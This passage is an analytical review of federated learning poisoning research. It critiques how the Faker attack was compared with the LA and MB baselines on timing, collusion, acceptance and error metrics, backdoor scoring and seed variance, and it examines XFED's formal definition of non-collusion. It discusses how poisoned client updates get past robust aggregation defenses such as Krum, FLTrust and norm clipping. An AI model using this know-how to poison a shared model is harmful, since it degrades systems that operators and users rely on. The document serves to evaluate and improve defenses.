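| ShieldFL | 0.152 / 0.231 / 0.293 | 0.235 / 0.835 / 0.459 | 0.242 / 0.335 / 0.362 |

Faker was the fastest attack in all 18 cells. The faster baseline took about six times as long as Faker against Krum on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but less than twice as long in 13 of the cells.

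Small differences in this table may be noise, since each cell holds one figure with no indication of spread. Against Krum, LA took 5.6 times as long on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR10, but against norm clipping it took 4.8 times as long on CIFAR10, so network size can't explain both results.

### What stayed unequal

Wang and colleagues assume that every attacker knows which defense the server uses, but Faker benefits more from this knowledge because they worked out how it should attack each defense. Other researchers had designed LA and MB for other aggregation rules, and Fang and colleagues had targeted only Krum among these six defenses. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own versions of the baselines, following the "basic ideas" of the originals. If an adapted version does badly, we can't tell whether the original idea or the adaptation is at fault. For FLTrust, an alternative already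 existed, because Cao and colleagues had tuned an attack to it.

The choice of defenses also favors Faker, because all six evaluate models by length, distance or direction, which is the weakness Faker exploits. The test omits trimmed mean and median, for which Fang and colleagues built a separate version of their attack.

LA may not have gained much from being allowed to collude. In the original attack, pooling information let the malicious clients correctly guess the direction of change for up to 76% of the parameters. Wang and colleagues describe LA as starting from a random vector of 1s and −1s, which would be right for only about half of them. If their code matches this description, LA's clients lost one of the main benefits of colluding.

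Wang and colleagues also added a lower limit to norm clipping, set at four-fifths of the usual upper limit, to stop attackers from submitting models with very small parameters. They acknowledge that the two limits together make it harder for LA and MB to produce an acceptable model. Faker aims for the upper limit, so the lower one doesn't affect it.

All of this can affect the times as well as the damage, because a trial-and-error search usually takes longest when nothing it tries works.

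### Faker's speed depends on using two groups

Wang and colleagues also timed Faker with more groups. The table gives the times against Krum, in seconds, next to those of the baselines.

| Dataset | Faker, 2 groups | Faker, $J/2$ groups | Faker, $J$ groups | LA | MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.827 | 2.365 | 6.236 | 5.812 | 5.064 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.234 | 14.782 | 45.247 | 40.632 | 39.115 |
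| CIFAR10 | 4.242 | 12.982 | 53.652 | 7.254 | 7.143 |

When every parameter is its own group, Faker is slower than both baselines in all 18 combinations of defense and dataset. With $J/2$ groups, it is faster than both in only two, Krum on MNIST and Krum on Fashion-MNIST.

The extra groups hardly increase the damage. Against Krum on MNIST, the error rate was 0.66 with two groups and 0.67 with $J$ groups, and no other combination gained more than 3 percentage points. Using two groups is therefore sensible for an attacker, and it isn't unfair, since LA and MB use only one multiplier. But Wang and colleagues tested only whether their own attack could run faster without losing strength, not whether the baselines could.

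The times also don't fit the paper's complexity analysis of Faker, in which the work grows at worst in proportion to the number of groups, or $O(T)$. Going from two groups to $J$ should then multiply the time by $J/2$, which is in the tens or hundreds of thousands for networks of this kind. Against Krum on MNIST, the time grew by a factor of only 7.5, so most of the 0.827 seconds must go to work that doesn't depend on the grouping. The formula for Krum requires little more than the distance between two models, which a desktop can compute in milliseconds for a small network, so much of that time is probably overhead in the code.

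### The baselines' speed depends on when they stop searching

The threshold of $10^{-5}$ limits how long LA and MB search, while Faker doesn't search at all. Wang and colleagues don't explain how their versions of LA and MB apply the threshold. In the original attack on Krum, the attacker repeatedly halves the size of the change, $\lambda$, and Fang and colleagues use the same threshold to end this search.

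If the adapted LA works in the same way, starts from $\lambda = 1$ and never succeeds, it makes 17 trials. Its 5.812 seconds against Krum on MNIST then average 0.34 seconds per trial. From this average, we can estimate how long it would have taken with other thresholds.

| Threshold | Trials | LA's estimated time | Compared with Faker's 0.827 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 7 | 2.4 s | 2.9 times |
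| $10^{-3}$ | 10 | 3.4 s | 4.1 times |
| $10^{-5}$ | 17 | 5.8 s (measured) | 7.0 times |
| $10^{-8}$ | 27 | 9.2 s | 11.2 times |

A threshold of $10^{-3}$ would probably have weakened LA only slightly, because the skipped trials change each parameter by less than a thousandth. A looser threshold would probably shorten MB's search too.

The assumption that LA's search usually failed is plausible, because LA got a poisoned model past Krum in only 4% of rounds on MNIST and in none on Fashion-MNIST. Some searches may have succeeded against the attacker's own copy of Krum and then failed at the server. But if most searches failed, LA's times against Krum mainly measure unsuccessful attacks. An attacker whose first trial worked would have finished in about a third of a second, faster than Faker.

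An attack's running time also depends on how long each trial takes. To test a candidate against norm clipping, the attacker only has to compute the length of one model, but testing it against Krum requires computing its distances to several others. On MNIST, LA took over 200 times as long against Krum as against norm clipping.

### One device or twenty

Timing one device is a reasonable way to measure a single client's work, but it is less informative for a colluding attack, in which one client can do the work for everyone. If one LA client builds the poisoned model and shares it with the other 19, the group needs 5.8 seconds of computation, or 0.29 seconds per attacker. Twenty independent Faker clients need 0.827 seconds each, or 16.5 seconds in total. Faker is therefore seven times faster on one device but needs nearly three times as much computation across the group.

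The same reversal occurs in every cell of the timing table. With 20 attackers, a baseline would have to be more than 20 times slower than Faker to take more total time, but the largest ratio is about eight. Against Krum on MNIST, Faker's total time exceeds LA's at eight attackers. This figure is rough because LA's time probably changes with the number of models in the pool.

However, comparing 20 separate Faker computations with one shared LA computation is unfair to Faker. Wang and colleagues describe a cooperative version of Faker for attacking Krum, in which one attacker sends its poisoned model to the others and they all submit it. They give no times for this version, so the computation totals below for 20 attackers assume that building the shared model takes as long as it does for a client working alone.

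| Krum on MNIST | Every attacker computes its own | One attacker computes for all |
|---|---|---|
| LA | 116 s | 5.8 s |
| MB | 101 s | 5.1 s |
| Faker | 16.5 s | 0.83 s |

Faker needs the least computation in both columns. LA appears to need less only if we compare its right-hand cell with Faker's left-hand cell, which is the same kind of mistake the invented team made when it ranked its two attacks.

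Which total matters depends on what limits the attacker. If the server closes the round after a fixed time, elapsed time matters, and 20 independent Faker clients working in parallel finish in 0.83 seconds. If the attacker pays for computing time, the sum over all devices matters. If phone owners might notice a drained battery, the load on each phone matters. None of these limits applied in the simulation, because Wang and colleagues assume that every client has the resources to submit its model in time, so a slow attack never missed a round.

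Faker (2023) argues that LA and MB would be impractical on mobile devices when the server uses Krum, but it includes no tests on phones. The argument holds only if a phone has to do the search. Colluding phones could instead send their models to the attacker's desktop and wait for the result.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test on four other datasets with five clients, only one of them malicious, so there was no sharing between attackers. These are the times against Krum, in seconds.

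| Dataset | LA | MB | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) | 75.0 | 74.2 | 7.1 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 78.5 | 73.2 | 6.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images in 200 classes) | 89.6 | 80.3 | 10.3 |
| Reuters (news articles) | 6.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

Faker was between 3.4 and 10.6 times as fast as the faster baseline. This is the paper's best evidence that Faker is quicker, because each attacker works alone and one device's time is therefore the total. The size of the lead still depends on the threshold. It also depends on how a lone LA or MB client makes up for the missing models of its accomplices, which Wang and colleagues don't describe.

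The comparison also depends on when the timing starts. A backdoor version of Faker takes a poisoned model from another backdoor attack and adjusts it to pass the defense. Against norm clipping on MNIST, this version took 0.01 seconds, while the older constrain-and-scale backdoor attack took 0.03 seconds on its own. Either the first step used an attack much faster than constrain-and-scale, or the 0.01 seconds cover only the adjustment.

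### The cost of sending models

Timing the computation on one device also leaves out the time colluding attackers spend coordinating. The client that computes the attack has to wait for the others to finish training, collect their models and send back the result.

Wang and colleagues don't state how large their networks are. Suppose the model has about 532,000 parameters, a plausible size for a small digit classifier, and each takes four bytes. One copy is then 2.1 megabytes. Nineteen accomplices together send the coordinating client 40 megabytes of honest models, and it sends them 40 megabytes of poisoned ones. An ordinary client receives one model and sends one each round, so collusion adds 19 times the coordinator's normal traffic.

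| Coordinator's connection, each way | Time to collect and send the models | LA's computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 65 s | 5.8 s |
| 100 megabits per second | 6.5 s | 5.8 s |
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.65 s | 5.8 s |

On a slow connection, the transfers take 11 times as long as the computation, so a faster search would barely shorten the attack. The transfers add little time on a fast connection. Compression would shorten them. An independent Faker client makes no extra transfers, because it sends only the model that the server already expects. Cooperating Faker clients would make roughly the same transfers as LA clients, so Faker has a communication advantage only when its clients work alone.

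### Does cooperation make Faker stronger?

In what they call a preliminary exploration, Wang and colleagues also measured the damage Faker does with and without cooperation between attackers. This tests collusion more directly than their comparison with LA and MB, because the attack stays the same and only the communication changes.

In cooperation mode, the attackers exchange their honest models and combine them into an estimate of the global model, which should better approximate whatever reference the server uses. Against Krum, they also all submit the same poisoned model. Krum's score, as the paper describes it, is the sum of 79 distances when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. For a model with 19 identical copies, 19 of these distances are zero, so the others can be larger. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the permitted distance by $79/59$, an increase of about a third.

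The table gives the resulting error rates. According to the caption in the paper, all of them are for 20 attackers.

| Dataset and mode | Krum | Norm clipping | FLTrust | FLAME | DiverseFL | ShieldFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cooperation | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, single | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, cooperation | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
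| Fashion-MNIST, single | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR10, cooperation | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR10, single | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Cooperation never lowers the error rate in this table, but the MNIST row labeled "single" is inconsistent with the other two "single" rows. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give error rates for different numbers of independent Faker clients under the same conditions. The "single" rows for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 match their results for 20 attackers, but the MNIST row matches their results for 10 attackers in all six columns. With 20 attackers, the MNIST figures are 0.66, 0.18, 0.90, 0.43, 0.66 and 0.90, and two further tables in the paper repeat them.

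One possible explanation is that the authors copied the wrong row and 20 clients really did cooperate. If so, the benefit of cooperation on MNIST shrinks from 5 points to 3 against Krum and from 8 to 6 against norm clipping. Cooperation lowers the error rate by 1 point against DiverseFL and by 17 points against FLAME, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that cooperation works better.

Alternatively, both MNIST rows may come from runs with 10 attackers, and the caption is wrong. The printed differences would then be valid, but for a smaller group. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but this one seems more likely because nothing in the cooperative method explains why sharing models would make Faker so much weaker against FLAME.

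Nine of the 18 comparisons can't show any benefit from collusion, because the single attackers already reach an error rate of 0.90, the same as random guessing among ten classes. In the other nine, the average benefit is 4.7 points with the figures as printed, 0.9 points if we use the 20-attacker figures for MNIST instead, and 3.4 points if we leave MNIST out.

Even 3.4 points may be little more than noise. Wang and colleagues report that with Krum on Fashion-MNIST, the error rate was 0.40 without an attack and 0.34 with five LA attackers, and there is no obvious reason why an attack would improve the model by 6 points. But all five usable comparisons on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 favor cooperation, by 3 or 4 points each, so a small benefit is plausible.

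Faker's clients worked alone in the damage comparison with LA and MB, which put Faker at a disadvantage if cooperation does help it. Its lead there can't come from unequal collusion. Faker also did at least as much damage as either baseline when only one of the 100 clients was malicious, so no attack could involve collusion. The quality of the adapted baselines is a more serious reason to doubt Faker's lead. Wang and colleagues didn't run LA and MB with 20 clients working alone, so their experiments don't show how much either baseline gained from collusion.

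## Error rate, acceptance rate and accuracy loss: how the metric changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues scored Faker, LA and MB by error rate and by acceptance rate over 100 training rounds. They used the same setting as for their timings, with 20 of the 100 clients malicious.

This table gives the error rates, in the order no attack / LA / MB / Faker.

| Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
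|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.48 / 0.61 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.90 / 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.68 / 0.64 / 0.76 |
| Norm clipping | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.90 |
| FLTrust | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.30 / 0.25 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.85 |
| FLAME | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.30 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.90 |
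| DiverseFL | 0.09 / 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.90 |
| ShieldFL | 0.09 / 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.90 |

Faker passed in every round, for every defense and dataset. The next table gives the acceptance rates of the two baselines in percent, in the order LA / MB, and the test a round had to pass.

| Defense | The round counts if the server | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
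|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | adopts one of the poisoned models | 4 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 |
| Norm clipping | discards no poisoned model | 94 / 89 | 87 / 85 | 73 / 66 |
| FLTrust | accepts every poisoned model | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| FLAME | accepts every poisoned model | 0 / 0 | 45 / 37 | 100 / 100 |
| DiverseFL | discards no poisoned model | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ShieldFL | gives the poisoned model a higher weight | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

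Faker comes first or ties for first in every cell on both metrics, but the choice of metric changes the size of its lead and, in some cells, whether it leads or ties.

### Accepted but harmless

FLTrust accepted the updates from all three attacks (Faker, LA and MB) in every round on MNIST. Faker raised the error rate to 0.90, but the error rate was 0.08 under LA and 0.06 under MB, both slightly lower than the 0.09 without an attack. FLTrust gives an accepted update little weight if its direction barely agrees with that of the server's own update, so an attacker can be accepted in every round and have almost no influence on the model.

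Attacks with low acceptance rates can also have high reported error rates. On MNIST, Krum adopted a Faker model in every round and an LA model in only 4% of rounds, yet the error rates were 0.66 and 0.61. On Fashion-MNIST, Krum never adopted an LA model, yet the error rate rose from 0.40 to 0.90. The Fashion-MNIST acceptance and error rates probably come from different runs, or one of them is wrong. If Krum never adopted an LA model, it adopted an honest one every round, and a client that trained honestly on five classes should recognize many images from those five. This holds even though poisoned models can influence which honest model Krum chooses, because they count as neighbors of honest ones.

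In the extra test with five clients and one attacker, acceptance rate and error rate rank the baselines differently. Against FLAME on CIFAR-100, MB was accepted in 67% of rounds and LA in 53%, but LA caused a slightly higher error rate (0.90, compared with 0.87 for MB). Against FLTrust on the Reuters news articles, LA was accepted in 32% of rounds, MB in 25% and Faker in all of them, but the error rate was 0.64 for all three.

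A defense can also work without rejecting any updates. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tested two configurations that accepted every malicious update but kept high accuracy because they gave those updates little weight. The acceptance rate still matters in some systems, such as those that give clients credit or payment for each accepted update. An attacker in such a system earns the reward even if the update gets little weight.

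### Acceptance rates from different defenses

Wang and colleagues use different tests of acceptance for different defences, so the rows of the table aren't comparable. An attack on Krum counts as accepted if one of the 20 poisoned models gets through, while an attack on norm clipping, FLTrust, FLAME or DiverseFL counts only if all 20 do.

The all-or-nothing test puts attackers who work alone at a disadvantage. Suppose each of 20 different poisoned models independently has an 87% chance of passing. All 20 pass in about 6% of rounds, which is LA's score against DiverseFL on Fashion-MNIST. If each had a 75% chance, the score over 100 rounds would usually be zero. If colluding clients instead submit 20 copies of one model with an 87% chance, the copies pass or fail together and the score is 87%. The test didn't lower Faker's score, since its models always passed, but a slightly less reliable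 non-colluding attack would score far lower than a colluding one that got the same share of models through.

Acceptance rates are also easier to interpret alongside the rate malicious clients would get by training honestly. If the 20 malicious clients did so and resembled the rest, Krum would adopt one of their models in about 20% of rounds, five times as often as it adopted LA's on MNIST. A filter that rarely rejects honest clients would accept close to 100% of their models.

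### The ceiling at random guessing

With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer has an error rate of 0.90. An untargeted attack that reaches this rate can do little more damage. A model can do worse if it is systematically wrong, and Fang and colleagues reported one error rate of 0.91, but the error rates in Wang and colleagues' results never exceed 0.90. All three attacks tie at 0.90 in four of the 18 cells, and LA ties with Faker at that rate in a fifth cell.

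A tie at the ceiling can hide a large difference in strength. These are the error rates on MNIST when the server used ShieldFL.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | LA | MB | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A single Faker client did as much damage as 20 LA clients. Testing only with the usual 20% of clients malicious would have made the two attacks look equal. When attacks reach the same maximum error rate, the number of malicious clients each one needs to reach it is a better metric than the error rate.

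The ceiling is harder to spot when the classes are unequal. The skin-lesion dataset HAM10000 has seven classes, but about two thirds of its images show ordinary moles, so a model that always answers "mole" has an error rate of about 0.33. With five clients and one attacker, Faker raised the error rate from between 0.24 and 0.26 to 0.34 under Krum, FLTrust and ShieldFL. The model may therefore have stopped distinguishing lesions altogether, even though its error rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy averaged over the classes, with each class counting equally, would show whether it had. Under FLTrust, LA and MB reached 0.33 and 0.34, so Faker's lead disappears there.

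### Damage compared with what?

The measured impact of an attack depends on the baseline accuracy. On MNIST without any attack, the error rate is 0.48 with Krum and 0.09 with plain averaging. Faker raises Krum's error rate to 0.66. The accuracy loss is therefore 18 percentage points compared with Krum without an attack, or 57 points compared with plain averaging without an attack. Of those 57 points, 39 come from using Krum instead of plain averaging.

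Krum performs so poorly here because it adopts one client's model, and each client has data for only five of the ten digits. Without an attack, Krum's error rate was 0.14 when every client had all ten digits and 0.89 when each had only two. In the two-digit case, no attack could raise the error rate by more than about one percentage point.

Changing the reference can change the ranking of defenses but not the ranking of attacks against a given defense, because it shifts the impact of all those attacks by the same amount. These are the figures for Faker on MNIST.

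| Defense | Error rate under Faker | Impact against the same defense without an attack | Impact against plain averaging without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.66 | 18 points | 57 points |
| FLAME | 0.43 | 33 points | 34 points |
| DiverseFL | 0.66 | 57 points | 57 points |

Of Krum, FLAME and DiverseFL, Krum seems the most robust when each is measured against its own baseline, but FLAME seems the most robust when all three are measured against plain averaging. Krum and DiverseFL leave the operator with equally bad models, and Krum scores better against its own baseline only because its baseline accuracy was lower.

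The ratio between two attacks depends on the reference point. The abstract of Wang and colleagues gives Faker's advantage "in reducing accuracy" as 1.1 to 9.0 times. Under Krum on MNIST, Faker's error rate is 1.1 times LA's, but its impact, measured from Krum's own baseline, is 1.4 times LA's. Under FLTrust, the ratio of impacts is meaningless because LA's impact is minus one point.

Dividing the impact by the most the model could lose makes different datasets easier to compare. If $E_0$ is the error rate without the attack, $E_1$ the error rate under it and $E_g$ the error rate of guessing, the normalized impact is

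$$I_{\text{norm}} = \frac{E_1 - E_0}{E_g - E_0}.$$

A value of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the model is no more accurate than guessing. With $E_g = 0.90$, Faker's results are as follows.

| Defense and dataset | $E_0 \to E_1$ | Impact | Normalized impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, MNIST | 0.09 → 0.90 | 81 points | 1.00 |
| FLTrust, Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 → 0.60 | 43 points | 0.59 |
| FLTrust, CIFAR10 | 0.55 → 0.85 | 30 points | 0.86 |
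| Krum, MNIST | 0.48 → 0.66 | 18 points | 0.43 |
| DiverseFL, MNIST | 0.09 → 0.66 | 57 points | 0.70 |

Faker lowered FLTrust's accuracy by more percentage points on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR10, but by a smaller share of the accuracy that could be lost.

The formula fails when the model was already close to guessing before the attack. With two digits per client, all three attacks raised Krum's error rate from 0.89 to 0.90, which gives a normalized impact of 1.00. That change of one percentage point could be mostly rounding. In the same setting on Fashion-MNIST, ShieldFL's error rate was 0.90 before any attack, so the formula divides by zero. The formula also doesn't settle which reference to use, since Krum still looks better than DiverseFL in the table. On a dataset like HAM10000, $E_g$ should be the error rate of always predicting the most common class.

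A normalized score is also a poor measure of practical harm. If a product needs at least 80% accuracy, a fall from 85% to 75% makes it unusable, but with ten classes the normalized impact is only 0.13.

### Error rates that fall as attackers join

In several of Wang and colleagues' series, adding attackers seems to improve the model, although more attackers should do at least as much damage as fewer.

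| Series | 0 malicious | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA, Krum, Fashion-MNIST | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LA, norm clipping, Fashion-MNIST | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| LA, FLTrust, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images shifts an error rate near 0.40 by about half a percentage point, which is too little to explain this variation. The variation must come from training itself or from mistakes in the record.

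For Krum, training is a plausible cause, because the global model after each round is one client's model and the error rate depends heavily on which client Krum happened to pick last. The 0.11 in the second row is harder to believe. Plain averaging without attackers had an error rate of 0.17 on Fashion-MNIST, so if the 0.11 were correct, training with ten attackers would have produced a much better model than training with no attackers and no defense. Norm clipping's error rate on MNIST without an attack is also 0.11, so a figure from the MNIST results may have ended up in the wrong row.

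### Last round, best round or an average

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy after every training round, but they reduce those measurements to one number in different ways. Some report the accuracy after the final round. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, as does *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024). Mouri and colleagues average the accuracy over the last 10% of rounds.

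A hypothetical model settles at 90% accuracy without an attack. In a 100-round run under attack, its accuracy reaches 84% in round 30 and then becomes unstable. In the last ten rounds, its accuracy is 62, 35, 58, 31, 60, 33, 57, 30, 55 and 69%.

| Summary of the attacked run | Accuracy | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|
| Final round | 69% | 21 points |
| Best round | 84% | 6 points |
| Mean of the last ten rounds | 49% | 41 points |

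The same attack looks negligible, moderate or severe depending on the metric. The final-round score also depends heavily on when training happens to stop. The impact would have been 35 points if training had stopped one round earlier, and 60 points if it had stopped two rounds earlier.

Reporting accuracy from the best round makes sense if the server has clean test data and can go back to an earlier model. Without such data, the server can't tell which round was best. The maximum also tends to understate the damage when an attack makes the model unstable, because accuracy that fluctuates more is more likely to reach a high value by chance. Mozaffari and colleagues take the maximum over 2,000 rounds on CIFAR10, with 25 randomly selected clients in each. If 10% of clients are malicious, about 7% of rounds (roughly 140) include no attacker, which gives the model more chances to recover.

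An attack late in training shows the difference most clearly. Wang and colleagues let 20 Faker clients attack in a single round when the model had nearly converged. Against FLAME on Fashion-MNIST, the error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.34. A metric based on the model's best round would show almost no impact, because the model was already near its peak accuracy before the attack. An average over the last rounds would depend on how many of them came before the attack and how quickly the model recovered.

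For a model that phones use while it is still training, average accuracy over the last rounds is probably closest to what users experience. If accuracy is still falling steadily, though, this average understates the damage a longer run would show. The screening study on label flipping uses the area under the whole learning curve because the final-round accuracy of plain averaging and trimmed mean varied too much under poisoning. The area is steadier but also reflects slow progress early in training, which may not matter to an operator who releases only the finished model.

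### Backdoors need two scores

A successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so error rate and attack impact mostly fail to detect it. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), models with a backdoor had nearly the same prediction error as clean models under every aggregation rule, but the backdoor success rate was 94.9% with plain averaging, 49.8% with trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum.

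For the backdoor version of Faker, Wang and colleagues report main-task accuracy and targeted-task accuracy (accuracy on the part of the task the attacker wants to spoil). A successful attack lowers targeted-task accuracy but raises backdoor success rate. The table gives main-task / targeted-task accuracy for two of the three defenses they tested.

| Defense and attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
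|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, no attack | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Norm clipping, constrain-and-scale | 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.25 |
| Norm clipping, Faker | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.32 | 0.46 / 0.23 |
| DiverseFL, no attack | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| DiverseFL, constrain-and-scale | 0.92 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.23 |
| DiverseFL, Faker | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.49 / 0.11 |

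Faker beats constrain-and-scale on both scores in all nine combinations of defense and dataset, but part of the drop in targeted-task accuracy may be general damage. With norm clipping on CIFAR10, Faker lowered accuracy by 22 points on the targeted task and 11 on the main task. An 11-point drop in overall accuracy is visible, so the backdoor isn't very stealthy. On MNIST the drops were 47 and 4 points, which is much stronger evidence of a targeted effect.

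In the table, DiverseFL's main-task accuracy on CIFAR10 is 0.23 without an attack and about twice that under either attack. The 0.23 is probably a misprint, because the error table above gives an error rate of 0.52 in the same setting, or an accuracy of 0.48. If attack impact were computed from the 0.23, Faker would appear to improve the model's accuracy by 26 points.

Subtracting targeted-task accuracy from 1 gives only an upper limit on the backdoor success rate, and only if both are measured on the same inputs. If targeted-task accuracy is 0.52, the model gets 48% of those inputs wrong, but it may assign some of them to wrong classes other than the one the attacker chose.

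Backdoor success rate can also be misleading. If the attacker's target class is "bird", a model that labels every image "bird" scores 100%, even though its main-task accuracy with ten classes is 10%. If the test images include real birds, even a clean model scores 10% by labelling them correctly. Researchers should therefore leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class, report the success rate for a model trained without the attack, and report main-task accuracy alongside it.

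### Repeated runs

The initial model, the division of data and the selection of clients all involve chance, so training results vary. To see by how much, researchers repeat the experiment with several seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices. Wang and colleagues don't report how much their error rates vary, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 3 points is larger than chance alone would produce.

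Krum's results can vary a great deal between seeds. In the aircraft-engine study, its prediction error under untargeted attacks averaged 23.81 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.01. With so few runs and so much variation, the true average could be anywhere from roughly 11 to 36. Krum's results varied much less under backdoor attacks in the same study, so the spread for one metric can't be used to estimate the spread for another.

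Repeats may disagree in only a few cells of a table. *LiBRA* (2026), a study of how servers can select trustworthy clients, has 108 cells in its two main results tables, and repeats differed by more than 5 points in only three of them. All three cells test a backdoor on CIFAR10 against either Bulyan, a defense that combines Krum-style selection with trimming, or a lighter version of Bulyan. In one cell, two repeats ended near 10% and the third near 20%, so reporting only the median, about 10%, would hide the third. *LiBRA* shows each repeat separately for these cells. A gap of 42.6 points between the two versions of Bulyan persisted across all three repeats, and detecting a gap that large doesn't take many seeds.

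Mozaffari and colleagues ran five seeds and reported the median and standard deviation of the best accuracies. Five seeds is a common choice but barely enough for a formal test. When two methods run on the same seeds, researchers can compare them seed by seed, which removes the variation that affects both. If the methods were equally good, one of them would do better on all five seeds with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. This is the lowest $p$-value that a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences, can give with five pairs, and all four Wilcoxon tests in the label-flipping study gave exactly that value. With six seeds, the minimum would have been 0.031. The study's $t$-tests, which assume normally distributed differences, gave $p$-values below 0.004 for the same data.

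*Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026), a study of distributed backdoors, reports the range of the differences between paired seeds and bolds the cells where all five differences have the same sign. This is more informative than an average alone, but in a table of 18 comparisons with no real differences, about one cell would be bold by chance.

### Tracing a number back to its run

Repeating an experiment with different seeds doesn't correct errors caused by bugs in the code. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported performance.

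Readers also need to know which run a number came from. For norm clipping on Fashion-MNIST with 20 Faker clients, Wang and colleagues report an error rate of 0.34 in their main results and 0.24 in the table for their proposed defense, SPP, which compares only a random part of each model. Without run records, readers can't tell whether the settings or seeds differed or someone made a typing error. The same table compares SPP with an older defense that rejects models with abnormal error rates on clean data, and the two defenses have identical error rates, to two decimals, in all 54 cells.

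Identical results can be genuine. In the aircraft-engine study, Krum has the same mean and standard deviation under three different untargeted attacks. If Krum rejected the attacker every time and the seeds were the same, it would have picked the same honest models in all three cases. SPP and the older defense could likewise have identical results if both rejected every poisoned model and nothing else. Saved seeds and a log of which clients each defense rejected would show whether this happened.

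*Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* documents how it chose its settings. It used seed 0 only to choose them, then fixed them all in a configuration file before running the five reported seeds. It published a fingerprint of the file so that readers could detect later changes. It also discloses that no value tried for one attack setting reached the target of 90% backdoor success on CIFAR10, so it used the best, which reached 83.8%. The study kept a level of protective noise that had lowered two models' clean accuracy by 19.9 and 35.9 points on seed 0, and it discloses this too. A reader who saw only the backdoor success rate under that noise might credit the defense with a success that came largely from damaging the model.

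## XFED (2026): a formal definition of non-collusion, tested with unequal information

Faker's clients work alone, but they know which defense the server uses. In XFED, an attack by Mouri and colleagues, many compromised clients poison the model without communicating, seeing anyone else's update or knowing the aggregation rule. Mouri and colleagues also formally define attacking without collusion and test XFED against several attacks that have more information.

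### The definition

In words, an attack is non-collusive if the attacker shares no information, "explicitly or implicitly", with other compromised clients or an outside command server while generating the malicious update. To make this precise, Mouri and colleagues give each compromised client $i$ two sets. $P_i$ is what it knew before round $t$, such as its code, its own data and earlier global models. $K_i$ is everything it knows when it builds its update. The attack is non-collusive if, for every pair of compromised clients $i$ and $j$,

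$$(K_i - P_i) \cap (K_j - P_j) = \emptyset.$$

In other words, no two of them may have learned the same thing during the round.

Because the definition subtracts prior knowledge, it doesn't count shared malware as collusion, but it also permits any coordination the attacker arranges in advance. The malware could contain a fixed direction to push in, a timetable of which clients attack when, or a random seed from which every client generates the same sequence of vectors. Twenty clients could then send identical updates in every round and still count as non-colluding, because the definition restricts only communication.

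The formula has a problem with the global model that the server broadcasts at the start of the round. No client had that model before the round, so it belongs to $K_i - P_i$ for every client. Taken literally, the intersection is never empty, and every attack is collusive, including XFED. Mouri and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they list the received global models among the things an XFED client may use. We can repair the formula by also subtracting $B_t$, whatever the server sends to all clients in round $t$:

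$$(K_i - P_i - B_t) \cap (K_j - P_j - B_t) = \emptyset.$$

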